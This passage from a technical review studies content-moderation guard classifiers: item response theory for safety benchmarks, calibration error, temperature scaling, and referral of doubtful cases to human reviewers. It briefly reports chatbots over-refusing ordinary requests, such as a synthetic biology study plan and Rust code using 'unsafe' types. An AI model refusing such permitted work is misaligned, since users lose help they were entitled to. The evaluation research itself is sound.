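|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to build a pipe bomb | harmful | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| How lock picking works | benign | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
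| Request for a drug recipe in code words | harmful | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Joke about a religious leader | harmful | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| How to kill a frozen program | harmful | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

The last label is wrong. We can estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the log-odds that each guard gives to the label, plotted against ability. The slope is a, and the line crosses zero at b. The table lists the results (from unrounded scores), along with the average score margin and the Fisher information for a guard of ability 0.

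| Prompt | Flags | Average margin | b | a | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe bomb | 4 | 3.5 | −3.5 | 1.0 | 0.028 |
| Lock picking | 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0025 |
| Drug recipe | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.21 |
| Religious joke | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0025 |
| Frozen program | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −1.0 | 0.070 |

The average margin identifies lock picking as the prompt that every guard scores close to its decision threshold. It can't distinguish between the drug recipe, the joke and the frozen program, because all three have an average margin of 2.5.

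Item parameters separate those three but give lock picking and the joke the same difficulty and discrimination. The difference between these two appears only in how far the guards' scores fall from the fitted line. The scores for lock picking are all close to the line, and the slope has a standard error of 0.07. The scores for the joke are so scattered that the standard error is 1.6, and a different result from one guard could reverse the slope's sign.

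Confident contradictions like the one over the joke do occur. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked language models to judge what an automated verifier could check, and found agreement of 0.99 (1 is perfect) on clear cases. On borderline cases, the models gave confident and opposite answers, and some consistently leaned one way. Their instructions didn't allow hedging, though, so some of the apparent confidence may come from the format.

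The frozen-program prompt shows why the sign of the discrimination *a* matters. Its difficulty of −2.5 would suggest an easy prompt, although all four guards contradict its label. If the fit allowed only positive discriminations, as in the two large safety-benchmark studies, the prompt would look extremely hard. Margins alone would correctly show a fairly clear benign prompt, but they can't reveal the labeling error because they don't use the label.

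### Informative prompts and ambiguous prompts

Fisher information depends on the square of the discrimination parameter a, so tests built on it favour prompts that separate strong models from weak ones. In the example, the drug recipe has 484 times as much information as lock picking, although a guard of ability 0 has an even chance of matching the label on either. The mislabelled prompt has a negative a but still has 28 times as much information as lock picking, because squaring removes the minus sign.

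When an adaptive test selects prompts, discrimination can outweigh a large difference in uncertainty. A prompt with a = 0.5 and a difficulty equal to the model's ability provides 0.0625 units of information. A prompt with a = 2 provides at least as much if its difficulty is within 2.06 units of the model's ability, even where the model has a 98% chance of passing it. An adaptive test with enough prompts at a = 2 would therefore rarely use the one at a = 0.5.

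Prompts whose answers hardly depend on ability are of little use for ranking models, but a policy reviewer may want them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists ambiguity among the possible reasons for poor discrimination, along with wrong answer keys, irrelevant cues and skills that the total score barely covers. Someone has to read the prompt to find out which applies.

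A short safety test can reproduce a full ranking while leaving out most of the ambiguous cases. One of the selection methods that Spagliardi and colleagues tried takes prompts from each quarter of the difficulty range, but picks the most informative ones within each quarter. Before selecting, they discarded prompts on which the models' responses barely varied. The discarded prompts could include mislabeled ones where every model contradicts the label, which Land and Bikel treat as a warning sign in itself.

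A reviewer could instead start with prompts on which the guards disagree, then use the margins to separate cases where the guards are all unsure from cases where they confidently disagree. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that selecting scenarios where chatbots disagreed and filtering for sensitive topics turned up both over-cautious refusals and truly ambiguous scenarios.

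### Choosing a method

The best method depends mainly on what the results are for:

| Purpose | What is available | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Find one guard's close calls | its scores | score margin |
| Find one chatbot's close calls | its responses only | repeated sampling |
| Find texts that divide guards | verdicts from several guards, ideally with scores | split in verdicts, then margins |
| Find wrong labels | labels and responses from many models | falling response curves |
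| Compare how strict guards are | verdicts on shared texts | 2PL with guards as items |
| Rank many future models cheaply | responses from a large pool of models | 2PL with prompts as items |

Margins require by far the fewest model runs. Scoring 1,000 texts with one guard takes 1,000 runs, while collecting one response per text from each of 60 models takes 60,000. Spagliardi and colleagues consider item response theory worthwhile when people will reuse a benchmark for many models, or when each response is expensive to collect or judge. For a single evaluation, they suggest running the whole benchmark.

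The number of models matters most when the aim is to find wrong labels. With all 114 models, 98% of Land and Bikel's 100 most suspicious items were mislabelled. This share fell to 90% with 29 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. With seven models, counting disagreements did slightly better (75%). Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, but few operators could assemble that many independent guard models.

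### An experiment on guard classifiers

None of the text studies above compares fitted difficulty with measured distance from a guard's boundary. A direct test would need perhaps 30 guards that provide scores, from at least ten developers, and about 2,000 texts covering one kind of harm. The public datasets BeaverTails and WildGuardMix would be good sources, since *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* found examples in both on which language-model annotators disagree strongly. The sample should include both ordinary benign texts and benign texts close to a policy's edge, since *HaloGuard 1.0* treats false alarms on the two kinds as separate problems that need different training data.

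The researchers would have to record which guards had trained on these datasets, because a guard can learn a dataset's errors. Land and Bikel found one model that agreed with 78% of the suspect labels on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models.

The researchers could test the formal relationship by fitting harm levels with 20 of the guards and holding out ten. They would then estimate a and b for each held-out guard from half of the texts and check whether a text's distance from b predicts the size of the guard's score margin on the other half. Good predictions would mean that a shared harm scale can replace access to a guard's scores, while weak ones would suggest that most close calls come from quirks of individual guards.

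They could also plant errors by flipping 5% of the labels, as Chen and colleagues did when they flipped 20%. Random flips mostly affect clear cases and are fairly easy to find, so half of the planted errors should be in cases near the policy's boundary.

Finally, policy experts would review the 200 texts that each method ranks highest, mixed with 200 random ones, without knowing which method chose them. The experts need a way to separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents one for a language-understanding dataset, where annotators explain each label and then judge whether the explanations are valid. With 200 texts per method, the difference between 70% and 80% truly unsettled cases would be about 2.3 standard errors. The comparison should include a simple count of how many guards flag each text, because a reviewer has no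 reason to fit a model if that count finds as many unsettled cases as the fitted parameters do.

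## Calibration near the threshold and referral of doubtful cases

A score close to a guard's threshold means that a small change in the score would have reversed the verdict, but it does not show how likely the text is to be harmful. An operator needs that probability to choose a threshold and to decide which texts a person should check. The score gives that probability only if the guard is calibrated, and calibration matters most in the range of scores where decisions change.

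### Calibration error

A calibrated guard's scores match the observed frequencies of harm. To check this, researchers sort the scores into bins, usually ten of equal width, and compare each bin's average score with its share of harmful texts. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its number of texts:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) |h_m − p_m|

Here bin m contains n_m of the N texts, p_m is its average score and h_m is its share of harmful texts.

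Because ECE is an average, errors in a thinly populated part of the scale hardly affect it. The invented guard below scores 10,000 texts:

| Score | Texts | Harmful | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,000 | 90 (1%) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 300 | 60 (20%) | 0.40 | 0.012 |
| 0.99 | 700 | 693 (99%) | 0 | 0 |

The guard's ECE is only 0.012, but with a threshold of 0.5 it flags the whole middle group, which causes 240 of its 337 errors. If it passed that group, it would make 60 errors there and 157 in total.

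Audits of guards usually calculate ECE by comparing confidence, the probability that the guard gives to its own verdict, with the share of correct verdicts. This can also hide errors, because one bin mixes flagged and passed texts. Suppose a guard is 80% confident in 100 passes, all correct, and in 100 flags, of which 60 are correct. In this bin, 80% of the verdicts are correct, so the gap is zero, although the guard is overconfident in its flags by 20 percentage points. Operators should therefore compare the score itself with the share of harmful texts, especially near their own threshold.

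### Calibration at a cutoff

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose a measure designed for decisions with a threshold. They call it Cutoff Calibration Error:

largest value, over all intervals I, of |E[(Y − p) · 1(p in I)]|

Y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a benign one, and 1(p in I) is 1 if the score p falls in the interval I and 0 otherwise. For each interval, the formula adds up the differences between outcome and score for the texts whose scores fall in it, then divides by the total number of texts.

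Rossellini and colleagues' main result concerns an operator who flags texts scoring at least τ, with a loss of τ for each false alarm and 1 − τ for each miss. They prove that transforming the scores with any order-preserving function, which amounts to choosing another threshold, can't reduce the average loss per text by more than twice the Cutoff Calibration Error. The result holds for every τ, so a single measurement of this error is useful to operators who weigh false alarms and misses differently.

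In the example, the worst interval is around 0.60, and the Cutoff Calibration Error is 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.012. The possible reduction in loss is therefore at most 0.024 per text. With τ = 0.5, each error adds a loss of 0.5, so the guard's average loss is 0.0169 per text, compared with 0.0079 at the best threshold. The actual reduction is 0.0090, well within the limit.

This guarantee covers only the total loss, so it permits large errors where there are few texts. If the Cutoff Calibration Error is δ and an interval contains a share w of the texts, the average gap inside the interval can be as large as δ/w. Here δ/w is 0.012/0.03 = 0.40, which is the gap in the middle group. Someone who reviews only texts near the threshold still has to measure the gap there.

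ECE gives a stronger guarantee than Cutoff Calibration Error because no transformation of the scores can reduce the expected loss by more than the ECE, not even an unusual rule such as flagging only texts that score between 0.2 and 0.5. But when scores are continuous, ECE can't be estimated reliably from any finite sample, whereas Cutoff Calibration Error can.

Another measure, distance from calibration, is how far the scores would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. It can also be estimated, but a small distance doesn't guarantee good decisions. Suppose three-quarters of the texts are harmful, and a guard scores every harmful text just below 0.75 and every benign one just above. The guard is close to calibrated, because moving every score to exactly 0.75 would make it perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.75 it misclassifies every text.

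The theory also bears on how to recalibrate a guard's scores. Isotonic regression replaces them with a rising step function fitted to the observed frequencies, while Platt scaling fits a logistic curve, σ(Az + B), to the guard's log-odds z. Rossellini and colleagues bound the Cutoff Calibration Error of isotonic regression for a finite sample, and describe a case where Platt scaling leaves a substantial error however much data there is. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) show that a single isotonic fit does nearly as well as the best order-preserving transformation for a whole class of cost functions at once, so the operator needn't know the costs before recalibrating.

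### A threshold based on costs

Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. If a text has probability p of being harmful, flagging it costs (1 − p)C_FA on average and passing it costs pC_miss. Flagging is at least as good when (1 − p)C_FA ≤ pC_miss, which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss is ten times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/11, or about 0.09. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally costly. The costs τ and 1 − τ in the result above are these two costs, rescaled to add up to 1.

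The formula shows that poor calibration leads to a wrong decision when the score and the true frequency of harm fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The middle group in the example has a score of 0.60 but is harmful only 20% of the time. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard flags the group when it shouldn't. With a threshold of 0.09, flagging the group is right because both numbers are above the threshold.

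Calibration also depends on how common harm is. About half of the texts in many benchmarks are harmful, while the share in ordinary traffic may be far lower. If harmful texts look the same in both settings, and so do benign texts, lowering the harmful share from 50% to 1% reduces every text's log-odds of harm by ln 99, or 4.6. A calibrated score of 0.90 on the benchmark then corresponds to a probability of 0.08 in traffic. With the costs above, the guard should flag that text in the benchmark and pass it in traffic.

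### What temperature scaling changes

Temperature scaling is the usual repair for overconfident guards. It divides the log-odds z by a constant T, which researchers choose to fit a set of labelled texts:

p_T = σ(z/T)

This is Platt scaling with B fixed at zero. A value of T above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5. (The sampling temperature of a chatbot uses the same formula, but here nothing is random.)

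The logistic function always rises, so the scaled score reaches a threshold t exactly when

z ≥ T · logit(t)

At t = 0.5 the right-hand side is zero for any T, and no verdict changes. At any other fixed threshold, scaling changes the decision for some scores. The table shows which threshold on the original score would give the same verdicts as each threshold on the scaled score:

| Threshold on scaled score | Original score, T = 2.7 | Original score, T = 9 |
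|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.023 | 0.000004 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.977 | 0.999996 |

Scaling an overconfident guard therefore makes it flag more texts if the threshold is below 0.5 and fewer if it is above 0.5. This is desirable if the threshold comes from the cost formula, which assumes calibrated probabilities. But an operator who tuned the threshold by trial and error on the original scores has to replace t with σ(logit(t)/T) to keep the same verdicts after scaling.

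In the model from the second section, a guard's log-odds are c + kθ + ε, where the noise ε has scale s. Temperature scaling divides c, k and s by T. The discrimination, k/s, stays the same, so the indecision region keeps its width, but the location becomes (T · logit(t) − c)/k. For guard A with a threshold of 0.8, scaling with T = 3 moves the location from 1.19 to 2.58.

### The 2024 audit of guard models

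Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. Newer guards have since replaced most of these models, but the study is still useful because it tested different ways to improve calibration.

All nine classifiers were poorly calibrated. For prompts, the average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. For responses, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier built for HarmBench. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard assigned more than 90% confidence to most of their verdicts. Calibration also varied with the chatbot that wrote the response. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% for responses from Qwen and 37.3% for those from Koala.

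Overconfidence can't explain every result. On prompts designed to get around safety training, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% but an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 92.8%. That F1 score means at least 86.6% of the verdicts were correct, so overconfidence can account for no more than 13.4 percentage points of the ECE. If both figures are right, most of the ECE came from underconfidence.

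Liu and colleagues chose each guard's temperature on XSTest and applied it to all the benchmarks. This never reduced a guard's average ECE by more than 3.3 points, and it raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%.

They also tried contextual calibration, which measures a guard's bias on a blank input and subtracts it from the log-odds of every text. Unlike temperature scaling, this can change verdicts even at a threshold of 0.5. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction changes its verdicts just as lowering its threshold from 0.5 to about 0.005 would. Its ECE fell almost to zero on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which contain only harmful prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. A guard that flags everything does well on benchmarks with only harmful texts, so averaging them with the others can make a bad correction look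 better than it is.

Another of their tests shows that a guard's score can reflect something other than the text the guard is supposed to judge. They gave Llama Guard models a prompt followed by a blank response and asked whether the response was safe. Llama Guard 3's average probability of "safe" was 62.9% after safe prompts but 16.4% after unsafe ones.

### Safety-Flag

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran the same tests on general-purpose models and guards. The benchmark takes 198 to 200 texts from each of seven existing datasets, about half of them harmful and half benign. The main part covers six open general-purpose models, which chose between option A (flag) and option B (don't flag). Hu derived each model's confidence from the probabilities of the two letters.

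| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | Fitted T | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.125 | 5.9 | 0.038 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.169 | 6.2 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.194 | 8.1 | 0.051 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.198 | 5.7 | 0.035 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.125 | 2.7 | 0.048 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 9.0 | 0.118 |

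Llama and OLMo fail in opposite directions, with criteria of −2.1 and 1.2 under the log-odds formulas from the second section. Llama's sensitivity is only 0.8, compared with 2.1 for OLMo and 3.5 for Gemma, so its misplaced threshold is only part of its problem.

Some of these leanings come from the format of the question. Hu replaced the letters with "flag" and "don't flag" and retested four models on three of the datasets. The more common kind of error changed in four of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. On a dataset of moral judgments, OLMo went from missing 80% of the immoral actions to missing 2%, while its false alarms rose from 3% to 73%. Rewording the instructions changed the more common kind of error in only one combination.

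Hu found that all six models were overconfident, with average confidence of 94% and average accuracy of 74%. Temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, far more than in Liu and colleagues' audit. This is probably because Hu fitted each temperature on half of the texts and tested it on the other half, which came from the same seven datasets, while Liu and colleagues applied a temperature from one dataset to all the others. Operators should therefore expect results like Hu's only if they fit the temperature on labelled texts that resemble their own traffic.

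A low ECE after scaling also does not show that a model recognizes harm well. On a balanced benchmark, a model that gave every text a score of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones. Dividing Llama's log-odds by nine moves its scores toward 0.5 without making it any better at recognizing harm.

Hu also tested four guards, leaving out the dataset of moral judgments. Their false-alarm rates were between 3.8% and 18.7%, compared with an average of 32.9% for the general-purpose models, and their ECE was also lower. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful texts, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. Two of the guards, WildGuard and Aegis, were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmark.

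Hu then compared the models by average cost per text:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the share of harmful texts and λ is the cost of a miss in units of false alarms. Hu recommends OLMo when harm is rare. With π = 5% and λ = 1, OLMo costs 0.120 per text, the least of the six. But passing every text would cost only 0.05, and none of the four guards beats that either. Real traffic probably contains fewer benign texts that look harmful, so the true false-alarm rates may be lower. Still, the comparison shows how unsuitable a threshold of 0.5 can be when harm is rare. Hu writes that the choice of model is what sets its balance of false alarms and misses, but this is true only as long as nobody moves the threshold.

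### Reviewing the least confident half

Hu also measured the effect of having people review the half of the texts about which a model is least confident. The models' average error rate was 15% on the remaining texts, compared with 26% on all texts.

| Model | Error, all texts | Error, most confident half | Share of errors sent to reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
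| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.5% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 64% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Reviewing a random half would catch 50% of the errors, so using confidence to choose cases for review helps for every model, though not by much for OLMo.

OLMo has one of the lowest calibration errors but the smallest benefit from review. This is possible because calibration depends on the values of the scores, while review depends on their order. Temperature scaling preserves the order of confidence, so it can't improve the results of review. When Hu asked the models to state their confidence from 1 to 10, the stated values had a lower ECE than the token probabilities for all six models, but they were worse at ranking the errors.

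### Why reasoning guards can lose a usable threshold

Some guards write a chain of thought before their verdict. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, compared a three-billion-parameter guard of this kind, built for text and images, with ResponseGuard, a smaller guard that scores without reasoning. Both detected harmful responses about equally well (F1 scores of 76.6 and 77.3), but 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one.

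With scores like these, moving the threshold has almost no effect. Suppose a guard scores 850 of 1,000 harmful texts and 100 of 1,000 benign ones at exactly 1, and all the others at 0. Every threshold above 0 then produces the same verdicts and a false-alarm rate of 10%. To lower that rate to 1%, the operator would have to keep the flag on only a random tenth of the flagged texts, and would then catch 8.5% of the harmful texts instead of 85%. Na found a loss of about this size in the reasoning guard, which kept only about a tenth of its recall when false alarms were limited to 1%.

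This seems to happen because the chain of thought has usually reached a conclusion before the guard writes its verdict. The final token then mostly repeats that conclusion, so its probability reflects how clearly the conclusion was stated, not how doubtful the case was. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested this by stopping models after each token of reasoning and measuring the probability of "unsafe". For one safe prompt, that probability rose from 9% at the start of the reasoning to 99% at the end. The average over all the false alarms also rose steadily.

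They then compared guards with and without reasoning. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to classify safety was more accurate overall when it reasoned. But with false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 13.8% of the harmful texts with reasoning and 40.0% without. For QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, the figures were 16.8% and 30.6%. The disadvantage of reasoning shrinks as the limit on false alarms loosens, so an operator who cares mainly about misses may still prefer a guard that reasons.

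Saturated scores may not be the only reason recall falls when false alarms are limited. On HarmBench responses, the fine-tuned model with reasoning had a recall of 89.0% at its normal threshold but 0.0% with false alarms limited to 1%. Some texts labelled benign therefore had the highest scores. A 1% limit allows very few false alarms, so a few wrong or disputed labels can greatly reduce measured recall.

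Chegini and colleagues tried several remedies. Asking the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 made results worse, with 0% recall on several datasets, apparently because its answers took too few distinct values to allow a precise threshold. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised recall on one dataset from 21.5% to 40.1%. The simplest remedy was to average the scores from a run with reasoning and a run without. This gave 79.2% recall on one dataset, against 70.6% and 26.6% for the separate runs. But they tested averaging on models that check whether an answer agrees with its sources, not on safety classification.

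Sampling several chains for the same text would do little to recover a graded score from the guard that Na tested. Chance can affect the chain as well as the verdict, but two chains for the same text led to different verdicts in only 2.5% of cases, or 7.8% where images were involved.

ResponseGuard's scores were much more useful. Its ECE was 4.3%, and temperature scaling reduced it to 1.5%. When it referred the least confident half of the cases, its error rate on the rest was 5.5%, compared with 17.2% on all cases. For images alone, the rate fell from 20.1% to 8.4%. Na didn't test the same model with and without reasoning, so other differences between the two guards may contribute to the contrast. Chegini and colleagues compared the same models in both modes, so their results are better evidence that reasoning is responsible.

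### The referral band

Reviewing half of all texts is an arbitrary choice. If we know what a review costs, we can derive which texts are worth referring. Let r be the cost of a review, and suppose for now that reviewers are always right. A text with probability p of being harmful then has three possible costs: pC_miss for passing it, (1 − p)C_FA for flagging it and r for referring it. Referral is the cheapest when r is below both of the others. The rule is therefore:

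- pass the text if p is below r/C_miss
- flag it if p is above 1 − r/C_FA
- refer it if p is between these limits

With C_miss = 10, C_FA = 1 and r = 0.2, the limits are 0.02 and 0.8.

| Probability of harm | Cost of passing | Cost of flagging | Cost of referring | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.2 | pass |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | refer |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | refer |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | flag |

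As r rises, the band narrows, and it disappears when r reaches C_FA × C_miss / (C_FA + C_miss), which is 0.91 here. At that point both limits equal 0.09, the cost-based threshold. A review saves the most for a text at that threshold. An operator limited to a fixed number of reviews should rank texts by the smaller of pC_miss and (1 − p)C_FA and refer those with the highest values.

Hu and Na instead referred the texts with the lowest confidence. Confidence is lowest when the probability that a text is harmful is 0.5, so their method is best only if the two errors carry equal losses. Referring every text with a confidence below 80% would send those with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to review. A text with a 10% chance of being harmful would then pass automatically, with an average loss of 1, five times the loss from a review.

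The limits apply to calibrated probabilities, and applying them to overconfident scores shifts them badly. Suppose a guard needs a temperature of 3 to be calibrated, but its operator applies the limits to the original scores. A score of 0.02 then corresponds to a calibrated probability of 0.21. The guard would pass such texts automatically at an average cost of 2.1, more than ten times the cost of a review. A guard whose scores are nearly all 0 or 1 would refer almost nothing, however many mistakes it made.

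Checking calibration at the lower limit takes a lot of labelled data. If 2% of a sample of 1,000 texts in that range are harmful, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points, so the true share could easily be from about 1% to 3%.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer gives the wrong verdict with probability e, referral costs r + e(pC_miss + (1 − p)C_FA), and the limits become

lower limit = (r + eC_FA) / ((1 − e)C_miss + eC_FA)

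upper limit = ((1 − e)C_FA − r) / ((1 − e)C_FA + eC_miss)

With e = 5%, the lower limit barely moves, from 0.02 to 0.026, but the upper limit falls from 0.8 to 0.52. When a text is probably harmful, even a small chance that the reviewer lets it through is worse than the risk of flagging it unnecessarily. Assuming a single error rate is generous, since the texts that guards find doubtful may also be harder than average for people, partly because of gaps in the written policy.

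### Referral on unfamiliar texts

Guards often judge kinds of text that were absent from the data used to set the limits. Two papers from October 2026 tested referral on such text.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, built calibration into a guard's training. They took 1,000 safety cases and presented each in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. For each version of a case, they calculated q, the average probability that the guard gave to the correct label in the other versions. If the guard's confidence in one version is c, the training penalty is

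0.2 × max(0, c − q − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, q − c − 0.05)²

The penalty for confidence more than 0.05 above q is therefore twice the penalty for confidence the same distance below it. For example, the penalty is 0.008 when c = 0.95 and q = 0.70, and 0.004 when the values are reversed.

Pham and colleagues tested the guard on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies. Its ECE was between 5.9% and 10.0%, compared with 25.4% to 38.1% for the same guard trained without the penalty. Temperature scaling reduced ECE less, to between 12.3% and 22.4%. This fits the contrast between Hu's results and those of Liu and colleagues, because Pham and colleagues also fitted the temperature on data unlike the test data.

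For referral, they chose a confidence limit that let the guard decide at least 80% of the cases in their development data. The table shows what happened when they applied the same limit to the new benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Decided automatically, with penalty | F1 on those cases | Decided automatically, without penalty | F1 on those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 73% | 75.0 | 34% | 87.5 |
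| PolicyGuardBench | 78% | 67.2 | 42% | 79.9 |
| DynaBench | 76% | 82.3 | 41% | 85.4 |

The penalty kept the number of referrals close to the plan. Without it, reviewers would have received about three times as many cases as intended. It isn't clear whether the penalty also made the guard better at recognizing which of its verdicts were wrong, because the versions with and without it decided different numbers of cases. Pham and colleagues don't report a comparison at the same number of referrals, which would settle this. On PolicyGuardBench, referring 22% of the cases raised the F1 score only from 64.8 to 67.2.

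Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, consider guards that give only a label, at companies whose privacy rules stop staff from reading users' texts. They used public datasets to train a second model to estimate the probability that the guard's verdict is correct. They used 13 datasets and three guards, and each time tested the second model on a dataset it hadn't seen.

The estimates ranked the verdicts fairly well. Faulkner and colleagues summarize the ranking by averaging the error rate among the retained verdicts as the share retained grows from almost nothing to 100%. The best second model for each guard reduced this average from 0.33–0.44 to 0.17–0.22. An operator who allowed a 15% error rate could automatically accept 37.5–52.0% of the verdicts, depending on the guard. At a 10% limit, the share fell to 23.8–36.1%.

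The probabilities were poorly calibrated on unseen datasets, with an ECE of at least 0.206. An operator could use them to decide which verdicts to review first, but not to apply the limits of the referral band or to estimate how often the guard is wrong. Even the results at 15% are somewhat optimistic, because finding the point where the error rate reaches 15% requires correct labels for the test data, which a company that can't inspect its users' texts wouldn't have.

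Estimating whether a known verdict is correct is also equivalent to classifying the text again. If the guard flagged a text and the second model assigns a 30% probability to the flag being right, it has given the text a 30% probability of being harmful. Much of the benefit may therefore come from adding another, often better, classifier. Accuracy improved most for Granite Guardian, the weakest of the three guards, which was right only 58% of the time. The largest gain overall came from using GPT-5.4 to judge the verdicts, but its interface didn't provide the probabilities needed to rank them.

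## What undecided cases show about gaps in policy

Raising a guard's threshold moves its indecision region even though the policy it is supposed to enforce stays the same, so the region describes the guard rather than the policy. An undecided case becomes evidence about the policy when people who know the rules and apply them carefully also disagree on the verdict.

A policy gap is a case that the written rules leave unsettled or settle in two ways. More training can't close such a gap, because annotators who read an unclear rule differently will contradict each other no matter how many labels they produce.

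### Four causes and a test for each

Indecision has three other common causes. The verdict may vary by chance, the classifier's training data may have lacked similar cases, or the label may be wrong or disputed. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most work.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | rerun the case | nearly all reruns give the same verdict |
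| Missing training coverage | compare other classifiers under the same policy | the others agree confidently |
| Wrong or disputed label | have experts apply the written rule independently | experts agree against the label, or disagree about how one rule applies |
| Missing or contradictory rule | rewrite the rule and measure again | experts first cite different rules or none, then agree after the rewrite |

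Suppose a user asks where people usually hide GPS trackers on cars. Someone who fears a former partner needs the answer to search their own car, but a stalker could use it to choose a hiding place. In this invented example, one rule in the operator's policy requires the guard to flag requests that would help someone track another person without consent, and another requires it to pass questions about personal safety. The question comes from a dataset that labels it harmful.

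### Rerunning the case

The operator's guard scores the question 0.52 on every run, just above its threshold of 0.5. The operator's chatbot refuses the question in 12 of 25 runs, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. That is clearly too many refusals for a chatbot that almost always answers. If it had refused only once, chance would explain the refusal and the investigation could stop.

Some of the variation may come from the judge, which the operator should check separately. Even without that noise, a refusal rate near one half shows only that the chatbot is undecided, not that the rules are unclear.

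### Comparing classifiers

If one guard is undecided about a question and several guards with different training data pass it with high confidence, the first guard was probably trained on too few similar examples. The operator can check by adding some to its training data and testing again. In the example, five of ten other guards flag the tracker question and five pass it, so the problem isn't limited to one guard.

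The guards must share a policy, because guards with different policies should disagree about some cases. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* compares disagreement among models from several companies with disagreement among five OpenAI models that share a published set of rules, the OpenAI Model Spec. The researchers generated over 410,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. A language model scored the responses of 12 models on each value, from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers then calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement.

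Three judge models then checked the OpenAI models' responses against the Model Spec. A response failed if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row below covers 1,000 requests:

| Requests | At least one of five models failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

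The researchers interpret a failure by all five models as a sign of a problem in the rules, because if the rules are clear, varied responses should include at least one acceptable one. But most of the increase in the last column comes from failures becoming more common overall. Among requests where at least one model failed, all five failed on 4.6% in the random sample and 6.2% in the last sample. Harder requests could produce much the same pattern even if the rules had no flaws.

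All five OpenAI models failed on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most and 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Disagreement is therefore a good way to choose cases for review, but the judges accepted at least one response in most high-disagreement cases.

Some of the splits were clearly caused by model errors. Claude Opus 4 refused a user's request for a study plan in synthetic biology because of an added safety classifier aimed at biological risks. Another user asked for code using "unsafe" types in Rust, where "unsafe" is an ordinary programming term. The larger models refused and the smaller ones answered, so an operator who trusted the more capable models would have sided with the wrong group.

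Operators can similarly compare versions of a policy. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that runs a trial policy in the background alongside the active one. Cases where the two disagree are worth investigating, but counting them doesn't give an error rate. Estimating the error rate requires examples with known labels or an independent review.

### Asking experts to apply the rule

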